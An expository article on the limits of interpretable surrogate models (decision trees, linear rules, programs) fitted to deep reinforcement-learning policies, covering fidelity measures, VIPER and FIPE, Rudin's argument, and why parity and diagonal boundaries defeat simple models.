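# Limits of interpretable surrogate models for high-dimensional learned policies

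## Deep policies and the simpler models fitted to them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is a neural network, a long calculation with up to millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can follow by reading them. A common response is to fit a much simpler model, such as a decision tree or a one-line formula, to the network's choices and read that instead. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines such a surrogate as an interpretable substitute for an agent's opaque policy. The surrogate is useful to the extent that what is true of it is also true of the network, or that the network is no longer needed.

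### States, actions and rewards in a small task

The usual first example is cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole upright on a free hinge. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents a standard software version. The state is four numbers: the cart's position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$, and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot{\theta}$. The agent can push left (action 0) or right (action 1), always with the same force, and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from upright, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version, which several of the experiments below used).

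One such run is called an episode. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes a loop in which the agent acts and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, repeated until the episode ends. The return is the total reward over the episode, so the best possible return in cart-pole is 500, or 200 in the older version. Training methods usually maximise a discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which a factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

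A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Many methods also estimate a Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Comparing the Q-values of different actions in a state shows how much the choice matters there. In the cart-pole task, the next push can undo a wrong one when the pole is nearly upright, but a wrong push near the 12-degree limit can end the episode. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) call a state critical when the wrong action there forfeits all later reward.

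A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs while that policy acts. A good cart-pole policy keeps the pole near upright almost all the time and rarely meets a lean of 11 degrees, whereas a bad one meets such a lean often. Two policies for the same task can therefore produce very different collections of states, and a surrogate learns from whichever collection its makers record.

### From four readings to thousands

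A person can still draw a policy that has four inputs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) maps a decision tree for the cart-pole task, with the pole's angle on one axis, its velocity on the other, and a colour for each action. Even this map shows only a slice of the policy, because it fixes the cart's position and velocity at zero.

Policies for larger tasks cannot be drawn in full. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car from 29 sensors. The network had three layers of 600 nodes each, plus smaller layers, and produced two continuous outputs, for steering and acceleration. Policies that take images as input are even harder to draw. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) worked with Atari video games, where the network's input is a stack of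 four 84-by-84-pixel frames, or 28,224 numbers, and the agent has nine possible actions in one game and 18 in another.

Images are hard to fit surrogates to because they are large and because their pixels have no fixed meaning. The angle of a pole means the same thing in every state, but a given pixel may show a ghost at one moment and a wall at the next, so a rule about single pixels would not explain the policy even if it were short. Researchers therefore compress the image or convert it into other features before they fit a surrogate. Qian and colleagues fit their surrogates to 16 numbers produced by an image-processing network. One resulting tree for the game MsPacman chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The rule is easy to follow, but nobody can say what feature 13 represents, and Qian and colleagues list this loss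 of meaning among their limitations. Bastani and colleagues avoided it in the game Pong by giving the tree named quantities, such as the position and velocity of the ball, but the surrogate does not describe how those quantities are extracted from the image.

### The main kinds of surrogate

The basic method is distillation. Researchers run the network for many episodes (Qian and colleagues used 1,000 per environment), record each state and the network's action in it, and fit a simple model that predicts the action from the state. The kinds of surrogate differ in the form of that model.

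A decision tree compares one reading at a time with a threshold and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. A made-up tree for cart-pole could be as small as this:

```
angular velocity of the pole > 0 ?
    yes: push right
    no:  push left
```

A tree of just this size, one test and two leaves, was enough for Bastani and colleagues to reach the full return of 200 in a version of cart-pole where the cart also had to travel to the right. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, define the general case recursively. A leaf returns its action, and a branching point $\eta$ returns

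$$T_\eta(x) = \mu_\eta(x)\,T_{\text{left}}(x) + (1-\mu_\eta(x))\,T_{\text{right}}(x),$$

where $\mu_\eta(x)$ is 1 if the chosen reading $x_j$ exceeds the threshold $\phi_\eta$ and 0 otherwise. Exactly one branch survives at each point, so every decision follows a single path.

A rule list is a tree with one restriction: whenever a test succeeds, the list gives an action at once. Only failure leads on to another test. Again with invented thresholds:

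```
if angular velocity > 0.3:        push right
else if angular velocity < -0.3:  push left
else if angle > 0:                push right
else:                             push left
```

People read a decision list from the top and stop at the first rule that applies. In a user study by Silva and colleagues, participants rated decision trees and lists as more helpful than a neural network and worked with them more efficiently.

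A linear rule multiplies each reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Qian and colleagues fitted this one to a cart-pole network:

$$f = 0.594 + 1.48x + 1.26\dot{x} + 3.97\theta + 2.62\dot{\theta}$$

One can turn $f$ into an action by rounding it to the nearest action number and clipping it to the valid range, as the paper does for its Atari games. Suppose a cart is at rest in the centre and its pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, falling further at 0.1 radians per second. Then $f = 0.594 + 0.199 + 0.262 \approx 1.05$, which rounds to 1, a push to the right. With the same lean and fall to the left, $f \approx 0.13$ and the action is 0. For a network trained on the same task by another algorithm, the weight on the angle was 38.7 instead of 3.97. A surrogate describes one network on the states it was fitted to, so it describes the task only indirectly.

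Rounding is tolerable with two actions. With more, it treats the action numbers as quantities, as though action 2 lay halfway between 1 and 3, when they are only labels. Qian and colleagues themselves call this use of linear regression ill-posed. Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum but doesn't treat the labels as quantities. For two actions, it turns the sum into a probability, $P(\text{right} \mid s) = 1/(1+e^{-f(s)})$. For more than two, it computes a separate sum $f_i$ for each action and gives action $i$ the probability $e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. In LunarLander, where a small craft has to land softly, their logistic surrogate gave probabilities in one state of 0.38 for firing the left engine, 0.31 for the right and 0.28 for the main one. The surrogate's action is then "left engine", although the probabilities were close.

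A program can do things that none of these models can, such as use earlier readings. Verma and colleagues obtained a policy for cart-pole which, in plain words, comes to this:

```
if (sum of recent cart positions) - (latest angular velocity) > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

The cart-pole program pushes towards the side the pole is falling to, unless the cart has recently been too far to that side. The better of the two search methods produced a cart-pole program that averaged 183.15 out of 200, against 197.53 for the network and a pass mark of 195. The racing program for acceleration is nearly as compact. It uses two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track, and holds engine speed near a target of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise.

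Trees are the most common surrogate. Saulières, whose selection of papers ends with 2024, counts 17 works that fit a tree to a network, nine that fit a graph of abstract states, five that fit a program, and two each for rules and equations. He separately counts methods that learn a readable policy from the start, which have no network to imitate. Hybrids of trees and linear formulas are also common. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) reviews trees that branch on a weighted sum of several readings, which makes them shallower but makes each test harder to read, and trees with linear formulas in place of fixed actions, which lets them fit more but makes each leaf harder to read.

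A model's form also does not guarantee that anyone can read it. The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted had three nodes for cart-pole, 769 for Pong and 9,757 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. A reader can check a single path through the half-cheetah tree but will not hold the whole tree in mind. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut down to three levels for legibility but report scores for the full trees, so the printed versions simplify surrogates that already simplify the network.

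### One decision or the whole policy

Each model above is a global surrogate, meant to cover the network's behaviour across the states it visits. A local explanation covers one decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) gives each input feature a share of one output by estimating how much the output changes on average when that feature is added to each possible group of the others.

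A local model can be accurate around its own state and useless elsewhere, so a collection of local explanations does not form a policy. SHAP values show which features mattered but do not provide a rule for choosing the next action. Qian and colleagues compute SHAP values to show which features matter (in LunarLander, vertical velocity ranked first for all three networks) and fit the surrogate separately, on the recorded states and actions.

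One can explain a single decision with a global surrogate by tracing the state's path through the tree. This path explains the surrogate's choice, but it explains the network's choice only if the two agree in that state. Even then, the network may have chosen the same action using different features.

### Three uses, three standards

People fit surrogates for different purposes, and papers do not always keep them apart.

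The first purpose of a surrogate is to explain a network that will keep choosing the actions. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) describes the goal as a transparent surrogate, such as a linear policy, that is also faithful to the trained expert's decisions. The surrogate has to match the network, including its mistakes. If the network brakes too late in fog and the surrogate does not, someone studying the surrogate would miss the fault. The usual measure of the match is fidelity, the share of states in which the two choose the same action.

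Others want to replace the network, and Verma and colleagues describe their method as putting human-readable source code in its place. A replacement only has to act well, so it doesn't need to match the network once it is in use. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and train trees directly on reward. In 4 of their 17 test environments, one of the tree methods beat the methods based on neural networks. But acting well requires more than a high average return. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reward mostly reflects behaviour under training conditions and gives little insight into new or unusual situations.

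The racing program shows how much these two standards can differ. On the easier of two tracks, the network finished a lap in about 54 seconds and the program in about 62. The program steered much more smoothly, with a steering standard deviation of 0.13, against 0.60 for the network. On four tracks not used in training, the network crashed and the program finished. The program is therefore a slower but in other respects arguably better replacement for the network. It would still be a misleading explanation of the network, because anyone who read it would expect smooth steering, and the network's steering is jerky.

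The remaining use of a surrogate is to replace the network in a proof. Formal verification, proving that a property holds for every input in a stated domain, is far easier for a small tree or program than for a large network. Verma and colleagues judged their network too large for the tools of the time because one leading verifier had been tried only on networks up to 300 nodes wide. They could prove properties of the program, among them that if engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the latest readings, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49.

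If the network's command never differs from the program's by more than some $\varepsilon$, the same claim holds for the network in a weaker form, because its successive commands differ by less than $0.49 + 2\varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$ bound must hold for every input to which the property applies. Close agreement on average is not enough, since a large gap on one unexamined input can invalidate the conclusion. This standard is stricter than the one for an explanation, but also narrower, because the surrogate may differ from the network in any way that preserves the property.

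Verma and colleagues verify a program and Bastani and colleagues verify a tree. Both propose to use the verified model itself as the policy, so neither needs the proof to carry over to the network. If the network stays in control, a proof about the simpler model does not by itself cover it, because the two can behave differently. Bastani and colleagues found a small example of such a difference in a toy version of Pong. Their 31-node tree had played perfectly in testing, but the verifier found a starting position from which its paddle could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, though they add that they could not tell whether it had others.

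Whatever its use, a surrogate's value depends on three things. The first is what a model of its form cannot express, however well it is fitted. The second is whether it still agrees with the network on states unlike those it was fitted to. The third, when there is a proof, is exactly what has been proved, and whether the proof is about the surrogate, the network, or a simplified model of the world in which they act.

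## What fidelity measures and what it leaves out

Fidelity is the usual evidence that a surrogate describes its network. For a surrogate $\hat\pi$, a network $\pi^*$ and a set of states $S$, Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, define it as

$$F(\hat\pi,\pi^*)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)\}.$$

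The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two models choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If $S$ is a sample from a state distribution $d$, $F$ estimates the probability that the models agree in a state drawn from $d$. The formula doesn't specify $d$, and the same two models can have very different fidelity under different choices of $d$.

### An average over chosen states

Suppose a surrogate for cart-pole copies the network while the pole leans less than 8 degrees and pushes the opposite way beyond that. If the pole leans further than 8 degrees in one of every 1,000 states the network visits, fidelity on those states is 99.9%. If researchers instead sample the angle uniformly between −12 and 12 degrees, fidelity is 67%. Both figures are correct, but researchers can't tell from either one that every disagreement occurs when the pole is close to falling. When the surrogate controls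 the cart, the distribution of states changes again, because its mistakes lead to states that the network rarely reaches.

A fidelity score also needs a baseline. If a network picks the same action in 80% of states, a surrogate that always returns that action has 80% fidelity and explains nothing.

Fidelity sometimes understates how similar two policies are. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* includes a pendulum task with 100 numbered actions. Each number stands for a point $a$ between 0 and $4\pi$, and the action applies a force of $3\sin(a)$. The sine takes most of its values four times over that range, so about four different action numbers produce nearly the same force. Two policies could therefore balance the pendulum with almost identical forces but rarely choose the same action number, which would give a fidelity close to zero.

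Return depends on the consequences of the actions. Over a 500-step cart-pole episode, a surrogate with 99% fidelity chooses a different action from the policy five times on average, and one such difference near the 12-degree limit can end the episode.

### How VIPER weights mistakes by their cost

VIPER, the tree-extraction method of Bastani and colleagues, uses the network's Q-values as well as its actions, so that the fitting takes account of what a mistake costs. It extends an earlier method, DAgger, which uses the actions alone. VIPER repeats four steps:

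1. Run the current policy for $M$ episodes. In the first round this is the network, and in each later round it is the latest tree.
2. Label every state in those episodes with the action that the network would take there, and add the labelled states to all the earlier ones.
3. Draw a new training set from this collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to $\tilde\ell(s)=V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a)$. Here $V^*(s)$ is the return the network expects from $s$, and the second term is the return after the worst possible action, with the network in control again afterwards.
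4. Fit a new tree to that set with a standard tree-fitting algorithm.

After $N$ rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes.

The training states come from running the tree, and the network labels them, so the training set includes situations that the tree's own errors produce. Each state's weight is the drop in predicted return from taking the worst action there. Suppose the network predicts a further return of 180 in two cart-pole states. If the worst push lowers this to 179 in one state and to 2 in the other, the weights are 1 and 178, and the second state appears 178 times as often in the new training set.

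Behind the weight is a loss that measures the cost of the surrogate's actual choice at step $t$:

$$\ell_t(s,\hat\pi)=V^*_t(s)-Q^*_t(s,\hat\pi(s)).$$

The loss is zero where the surrogate and the network choose the same action. Elsewhere it is the expected return lost by taking the surrogate's action once and then following the network. Summing these losses over the states that the surrogate itself visits cancels the intermediate values, because the value expected after one step is the value at the start of the next. The sum is therefore the network's return minus the surrogate's. If $\ell(\hat\pi)$ is the average loss per step over $T$ steps, this gap is exactly $T\ell(\hat\pi)$.

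This loss is hard to minimise directly, so the method replaces it with an upper bound, $\tilde\ell_t(s)$ wherever the models disagree and zero elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues then prove a performance bound for Q-DAgger, the general form of their method. Written in terms of return, it is

$$V^{\hat\pi}(s_0)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}(s_0)-T\varepsilon_N-\tilde O(1).$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average weighted loss that any model of the permitted form can reach on the states from all $N$ rounds. The last term doesn't grow with $T$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for at least one of the $N$ surrogates, if $N$ is on the order of $\ell_{\max}^2T^2\log(1/\delta)$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible weighted loss. The corresponding bound for DAgger replaces $T\varepsilon_N$ with $uT\varepsilon_N$, where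 $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the total reward. If one mistake loses all the reward for the rest of the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the possible shortfall grows as $T^2$.

The proof requires a convex loss, and the loss for decision trees isn't convex, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic version of the method in the theorem. The bound also covers only return, so a surrogate can satisfy it while disagreeing with the network in any number of states where the choice of action has little effect on return.

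In practice, the weighting produces much smaller trees. For a perfect score in Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think this is likely because VIPER prioritizes accuracy on critical states. For networks without a Q-function, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight then reflects how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, which is only an indirect measure of lost reward.

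### A corridor in which agreement misleads

Bastani and colleagues use a small constructed task in Theorem 2.3 to show how far fidelity and return can diverge. The task has a horizon of $T=3(k+1)$ for any $k$, so $k=9$ gives 30 steps. In this case, the agent starts at square 0 in a corridor of squares numbered from −9 to 9. A prize of 30 lies below square −8. Square 9 holds a slightly smaller prize of $30-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1; here we use 29.5. The episode ends when the agent collects either prize, walks off the left end, or tries a move that the square doesn't allow.

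The network walks left to −8 and steps down, for a return of 30. Suppose only two surrogates are available, "always go left" and "always go right".

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves before the episode ends | 10 | 10 |
| Moves that differ from the network's | 1 | 9 |
| Fidelity over those moves | 90% | 10% |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |
| Average loss $\ell$ over 30 steps | 1 | 0.017 |

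The left-going policy copies the network until square −8, where it walks past the prize. That one disagreement costs 30. The right-going policy disagrees in every square from 0 to 8, because at each of them the network would turn back. Eight of those disagreements cost nothing, since there is still time to return for the larger prize, and the ninth costs 0.5. (Counted over all 30 steps, including those after the episode has ended, the disagreement rates are 1/30 and 9/30. The published proof has $1-1/T$ for the second rate, which doesn't match this count but leaves the theorem intact.)

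The theorem compares the surrogates by the true loss $\ell$, whereas VIPER resamples states by the loss from the worst action. In this corridor, stepping down anywhere except at −8 ends the episode with nothing, so the loss from the worst action is 30 in every square the two surrogates cross, apart from the two ends. All those squares get the same weight, and a fit to the resampled data would still favour "always left". VIPER's weight distinguishes states where some mistake would be fatal from states where none would, but it doesn't distinguish a fatal mistake from a harmless one in the same state.

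### High and low agreement in Atari games

Qian and Zhao give measured cases of the same separation. Their method extends SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in *From Explainability to Interpretability* (2025) for small tasks with two actions. SILVER identifies the states where a network is close to switching from one action to another and fits a simple rule to them.

It starts from Shapley values, the shares that SHAP estimates. Feature $i$ out of $n$ receives the contribution

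$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(C)$ is the network's average output when only the features in $C$ are known. The contributions of all features in one state form that state's Shapley vector. SILVER sorts these vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters it finds the vector most nearly equidistant from the two centres, looks up the state behind it, and treats that state as a point on the boundary between two actions. In the original version, a linear regression through the boundary points gives the policy.

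For cart-pole, Li and colleagues obtained linear rules that reached the maximum return of 500 in 10 test episodes for all three networks they tried. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock itself out of a valley, two of the three surrogates earned higher returns than their networks. Li and colleagues present the higher returns as a strength, which they are if the surrogates are meant to replace the networks. But unless the gap is noise from so few episodes, it also means that those surrogates behave differently from the networks they are supposed to explain.

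Atari games break two of SILVER's assumptions because pixels aren't well-defined features and the games have more than two actions. As in ReShap, an image-processing network first reduces the frames to 16 numbers. Qian and Zhao recorded 1,000 episodes for each of three networks, trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, and computed a 16-number Shapley vector for each sampled state. MsPacman has nine actions, so it has nine clusters, and each of the 36 pairs of clusters yields one boundary point. RoadRunner has 18 actions and therefore 153 boundary points.

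When there are nine actions rather than two, a boundary point may lie near several clusters at once, and distance no longer determines which action belongs to it. Qian and Zhao therefore label each boundary state with the action the network selects there. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the labelled states. For MsPacman, they have only 36 examples to fit a rule over 16 inputs and nine actions, and all 36 come from regions where the network is assumed to have no clear preference between actions. Fidelity is measured over 100 episodes of ordinary play, where the distribution of states is different.

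The logistic surrogate for the PPO network in MsPacman chose the same action as the network in 82.9% of states but played badly. The tree for the DQN network in RoadRunner agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network. The cases involve different games and networks, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but they do show that neither agreement nor score reliably predicts the other. The corridor example suggests that the first surrogate may have differed from its network in a few states where the choice mattered a lot, and the second in many where it mattered little. Near-duplicate actions, as in the pendulum task, could also lower agreement in a game with 18 controls. The agreement percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

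Qian and Zhao also ran a study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Each participant saw MsPacman states together with the decision tree and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded response time, accuracy (whether the answer matched the tree's output) and, after four trials, trust on a five-point scale. Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants the same task for ReShap. Both studies test whether people can follow the tree, and a person could get every answer right without being able to predict the network's actions.

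Readability cannot make up for low fidelity. Suppose that, over the same set of states, readers predict a tree's action correctly 95% of the time and the tree has 55% fidelity to the network. The readers then predict the network's action correctly in between 50% and 60% of states. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) scores readability separately from fidelity, using automatic proxies for how easily a person could work through a policy by hand.

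### Fitting for reward or for agreement

In the corridor, "always left" is the better explanation of the network, but "always right" is the better replacement for it. They differ because neither permitted surrogate can reproduce the network. If the surrogate could take any form, an exact copy would have full fidelity and lose no return. The simpler the surrogate has to be, the more it matters which errors the fitting method allows.

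Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object to VIPER on this ground. Its loss favours samples where the choice of action affects reward, they argue, so a small tree may neglect the network's behaviour everywhere else, and its explanations there will be wrong. Their method, FIPE, puts agreement into the objective:

$$R(s)=U(s)-\eta\,\bigl(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\hat\pi(a\mid s)\bigr)^2.$$

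$U$ is the discounted return from that point, and a larger $\eta$ gives more weight to matching the network's action probabilities. After each round, FIPE keeps the new surrogate only if it does better than the old one on this combined score.

Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent commands three units on the map 3m and eight on 8m, so the surrogate has many more inputs on 8m. The table shows how often each surrogate won and how often it agreed with the network.

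| Surrogate | 3m: wins | 3m: agreement | 8m: wins | 8m: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER, tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE, tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

On the small map, fitting for agreement raised both agreement and the win rate. On the large map, agreement varies only from 76.5% to 79.1%, while the win rate ranges from almost zero to almost 80%. The VIPER tree and the support vector machine differ by 0.4 percentage points in agreement and 78 in win rate. Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues define agreement over the states that the network visits, but a surrogate wins or loses in the states that it reaches itself.

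VIPER earned the least reward on 8m, which is odd if its fault is giving reward too much weight. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to VIPER discarding many samples as unimportant, including rare situations that a complex battle depends on. The two best surrogates on 8m may not explain much, either. One is a nearest-neighbour model, which works by finding similar stored cases, and the other is a support vector machine with many inputs, which most people can't interpret.

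*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* combines the two aims differently, and its method comes with a guarantee. The advantage $A^{\pi^*}(s,a)=Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)-V^{\pi^*}(s)$ is what the network gains or loses by taking action $a$ once in place of its usual behaviour. With $J$ for expected discounted return, the paper adapts a known result to show that

$$J^{\hat\pi}-J^{\pi^*}\;\ge\;\mathbb{A}-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\bigl\|\hat\pi-\pi^*\bigr\|_\infty^2.$$

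The term $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions over the states that the network visits. The norm in the second term measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in the state where they differ most, so low average disagreement is not enough to make the bound useful.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no discounted return can exceed 100, and the factor in front of the norm is 495,000. If both policies are deterministic and disagree in even one state, the norm is at least 1. The guarantee then allows the surrogate to fall short by at least 495,000, which is true of any policy because returns cannot differ by more than 100. The penalty drops below 100 only if the two policies' action probabilities are within about 0.014 of each other in every state.

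The bound motivates the training algorithm, EXPLAIN, more than it guarantees the result. EXPLAIN penalises squared differences over recorded episodes instead of the worst-case difference, so it doesn't account for states outside the recordings. It has a practical benefit over VIPER because it needs only one fixed set of episodes and doesn't have to query the network repeatedly. On the pendulum task, adding the advantage term gave a higher and steadier return than imitation alone. On a version of MountainCar, where small errors matter less, imitation alone was sufficient.

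The paper's trading example shows how easily a good replacement can be mistaken for an explanation. The expert, a set of boosted decision trees, bought or sold a financial asset using prices, volumes and times. The linear surrogate's rule was essentially to buy if the best bid had more volume behind it than the best offer, and to sell if it had less. The surrogate's profit was satisfactory compared with the expert's, and the paper concludes that the expert had learned this rule. Yet the paper's own analysis of the expert found that most of the features were important. A similar profit is consistent with the expert using the rule, but also with it using a more complicated strategy that earns about as much.

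### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for such decisions people should build readable models from the start, because explaining an opaque one afterwards perpetuates bad practice and can do serious harm. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, but the part of her argument that concerns fidelity applies directly to surrogates for policies:

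1. A surrogate either matches the network on every input or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, then on some inputs it gives a false account of what the network does.
3. If it does, it computes the same policy, and nobody needs the network any more.
4. So an explanation of this kind is either wrong somewhere or makes the original unnecessary.

The argument is valid, and for deterministic policies the first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is right about deployment but not about training. In cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a method that trains a tree without imitating a finished network. After 200,000 episodes that method averaged 104.3 out of 200, while VIPER's tree reached 200. The network can therefore be needed to find the surrogate, even if it is unnecessary afterwards. Sampling also cannot show that a surrogate matches the network on every input, so a surrogate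 with a perfect test score may still fall under the second premise.

Most of the disagreement is over what follows when a surrogate is wrong in some states. People often rely on partial models, which is reasonable when they know where the errors are. Bastani and colleagues, for example, use a linear approximation of the cart and pole's motion that is good as long as the pole stays close to upright, so anyone using it knows when to stop trusting it. A surrogate with a similar statement attached, such as "matches the network whenever the lean is below 8 degrees", would still be useful even though it would be false as a complete account of the network.

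Rudin's conclusion that such explanations should be abandoned follows only if readers can't tell which parts are wrong. For a single past decision, they often can. If the network is still available, they can run both models on the same state and discard the surrogate's account when the actions differ. This removes the plainest errors, even if the two models used different features. The premise is much more plausible for future decisions, because a fidelity score gives the frequency of errors but not their location. The hypothetical cart-pole surrogate with 99.9% fidelity would be safe to rely on if its users knew about the 8-degree limit, but dangerous if they knew only the percentage.

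Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models depends on a separate empirical claim, that a readable model can perform as well as a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that for high-stakes decisions one should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and that it is unclear whether a black box is ever necessary. Results for policies are mixed. A tree matched the network in Pong once it was given named quantities as inputs. In half-cheetah, a tree earned 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but that tree is far too large to read as a whole. On the larger StarCraft map, each of the three trees won less than a quarter of its games.

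## Non-linear relations that simple models miss

A surrogate can fall well short of its network, as the three trees did on the larger StarCraft map, for three reasons. Its form may be unable, at any size, to express how the network's action depends on the state. It may be able to express this only in a model too large to read. Or its input features may lack something that the network uses, in which case no surrogate built on those features can match the network. A trained policy can present all three problems at once, so it helps to start with small artificial examples.

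### Parity

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network acts ($y=1$) only when exactly one of two switches is on. Its action is then the parity of $x_1$ and $x_2$:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the bits are independent and fair. With independent inputs, the least-squares weight on each one is

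$$\beta_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}.$$

Here $y$ averages 1/2 whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so the covariance of $y$ with $x_1$ is zero, and so is the weight on $x_1$. The same is true of $x_2$, so the fitted rule is $f=1/2$ in every state. Someone reading this rule would conclude that neither switch matters, although the action depends on both switches and nothing else.

With two or more independent fair bits, no single bit predicts the parity, because fixing one bit still leaves the parity equally likely to be 0 or 1. More data doesn't help a linear model, and choosing its weights differently doesn't help much. With two bits, a weighted sum and a threshold can get three of the four cases right, but not all four, because no straight line separates the odd cases from the even ones.

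A milder version of the problem arises with an agent that parks a car. To swing the car's nose to the left, the agent has to turn the wheel left when driving forwards and right when reversing. If it does both about equally often, a linear rule may give the car's heading a weight near zero.

Adding the product of the two bits as a third input lets the linear rule fit exactly, since $y=x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$. But the modeler has to know which product to add, and twenty bits have more than a million products of two or more bits.

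A decision tree can represent parity exactly, but only if it is very large. If a path leaves one bit untested, flipping that bit changes the parity but leads to the same leaf, so the leaf is wrong for half the inputs that reach it. An exact tree must therefore test all $d$ bits on every path, which takes $2^d$ leaves, or 1,024 for ten bits and 1,048,576 for twenty. A reader can easily follow one path of ten tests through the ten-bit tree, but not the whole tree. If every path is cut to nine tests, the tree still has 512 leaves and its fidelity falls to 50%, no better than a constant prediction.

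The usual way of fitting trees also fails on parity. Standard algorithms add one test at a time, choosing the test that gives the largest immediate improvement in predictions. With parity, no test improves predictions until all the other relevant bits have been tested on the same path, so until then the algorithm has no basis for choosing a relevant bit over an irrelevant one.

### A diagonal boundary

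A more common difficulty arises when the network's action depends on comparing two readings. Suppose it takes one action when $x_2>x_1$ and another when $x_2<x_1$, with states spread evenly over the unit square. The boundary between the two actions is the diagonal. An ordinary decision tree tests one reading at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes and can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

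With $n$ equal steps, each vertical strip has width $1/n$ and one horizontal cut. The best place for the cut is the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The tree then mislabels two small triangles, each with two sides of length $1/(2n)$ and an area of $1/(8n^2)$. Over all $n$ strips, the error is

$$n\cdot 2\cdot\frac{1}{8n^2}=\frac{1}{4n}.$$

A decision tree that tests one reading at a time needs a staircase of 25 steps, or 49 tests and 50 leaves, to approximate the boundary $x_1=x_2$ with an error of 1%. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of readings with a threshold, so a single split, $x_1-x_2\le 0$, represents the boundary exactly.

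The cost grows quickly when the boundary depends on more variables. Suppose the network compares the last variable with the average of all the others. One can divide the space of the others into a grid with $m$ intervals per variable and give each cell its own threshold on the last one. With $k$ variables there are $m^{k-1}$ cells and twice as many leaves, while the error falls only in proportion to $1/m$. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of leaves by $2^{k-1}$. For an error of at most 1%, the construction needs:

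| Variables in the boundary | Cells | Leaves | Numbers in one oblique split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 3 |
| 3 | 17² = 289 | 578 | 4 |
| 4 | 14³ = 2,744 | 5,488 | 5 |

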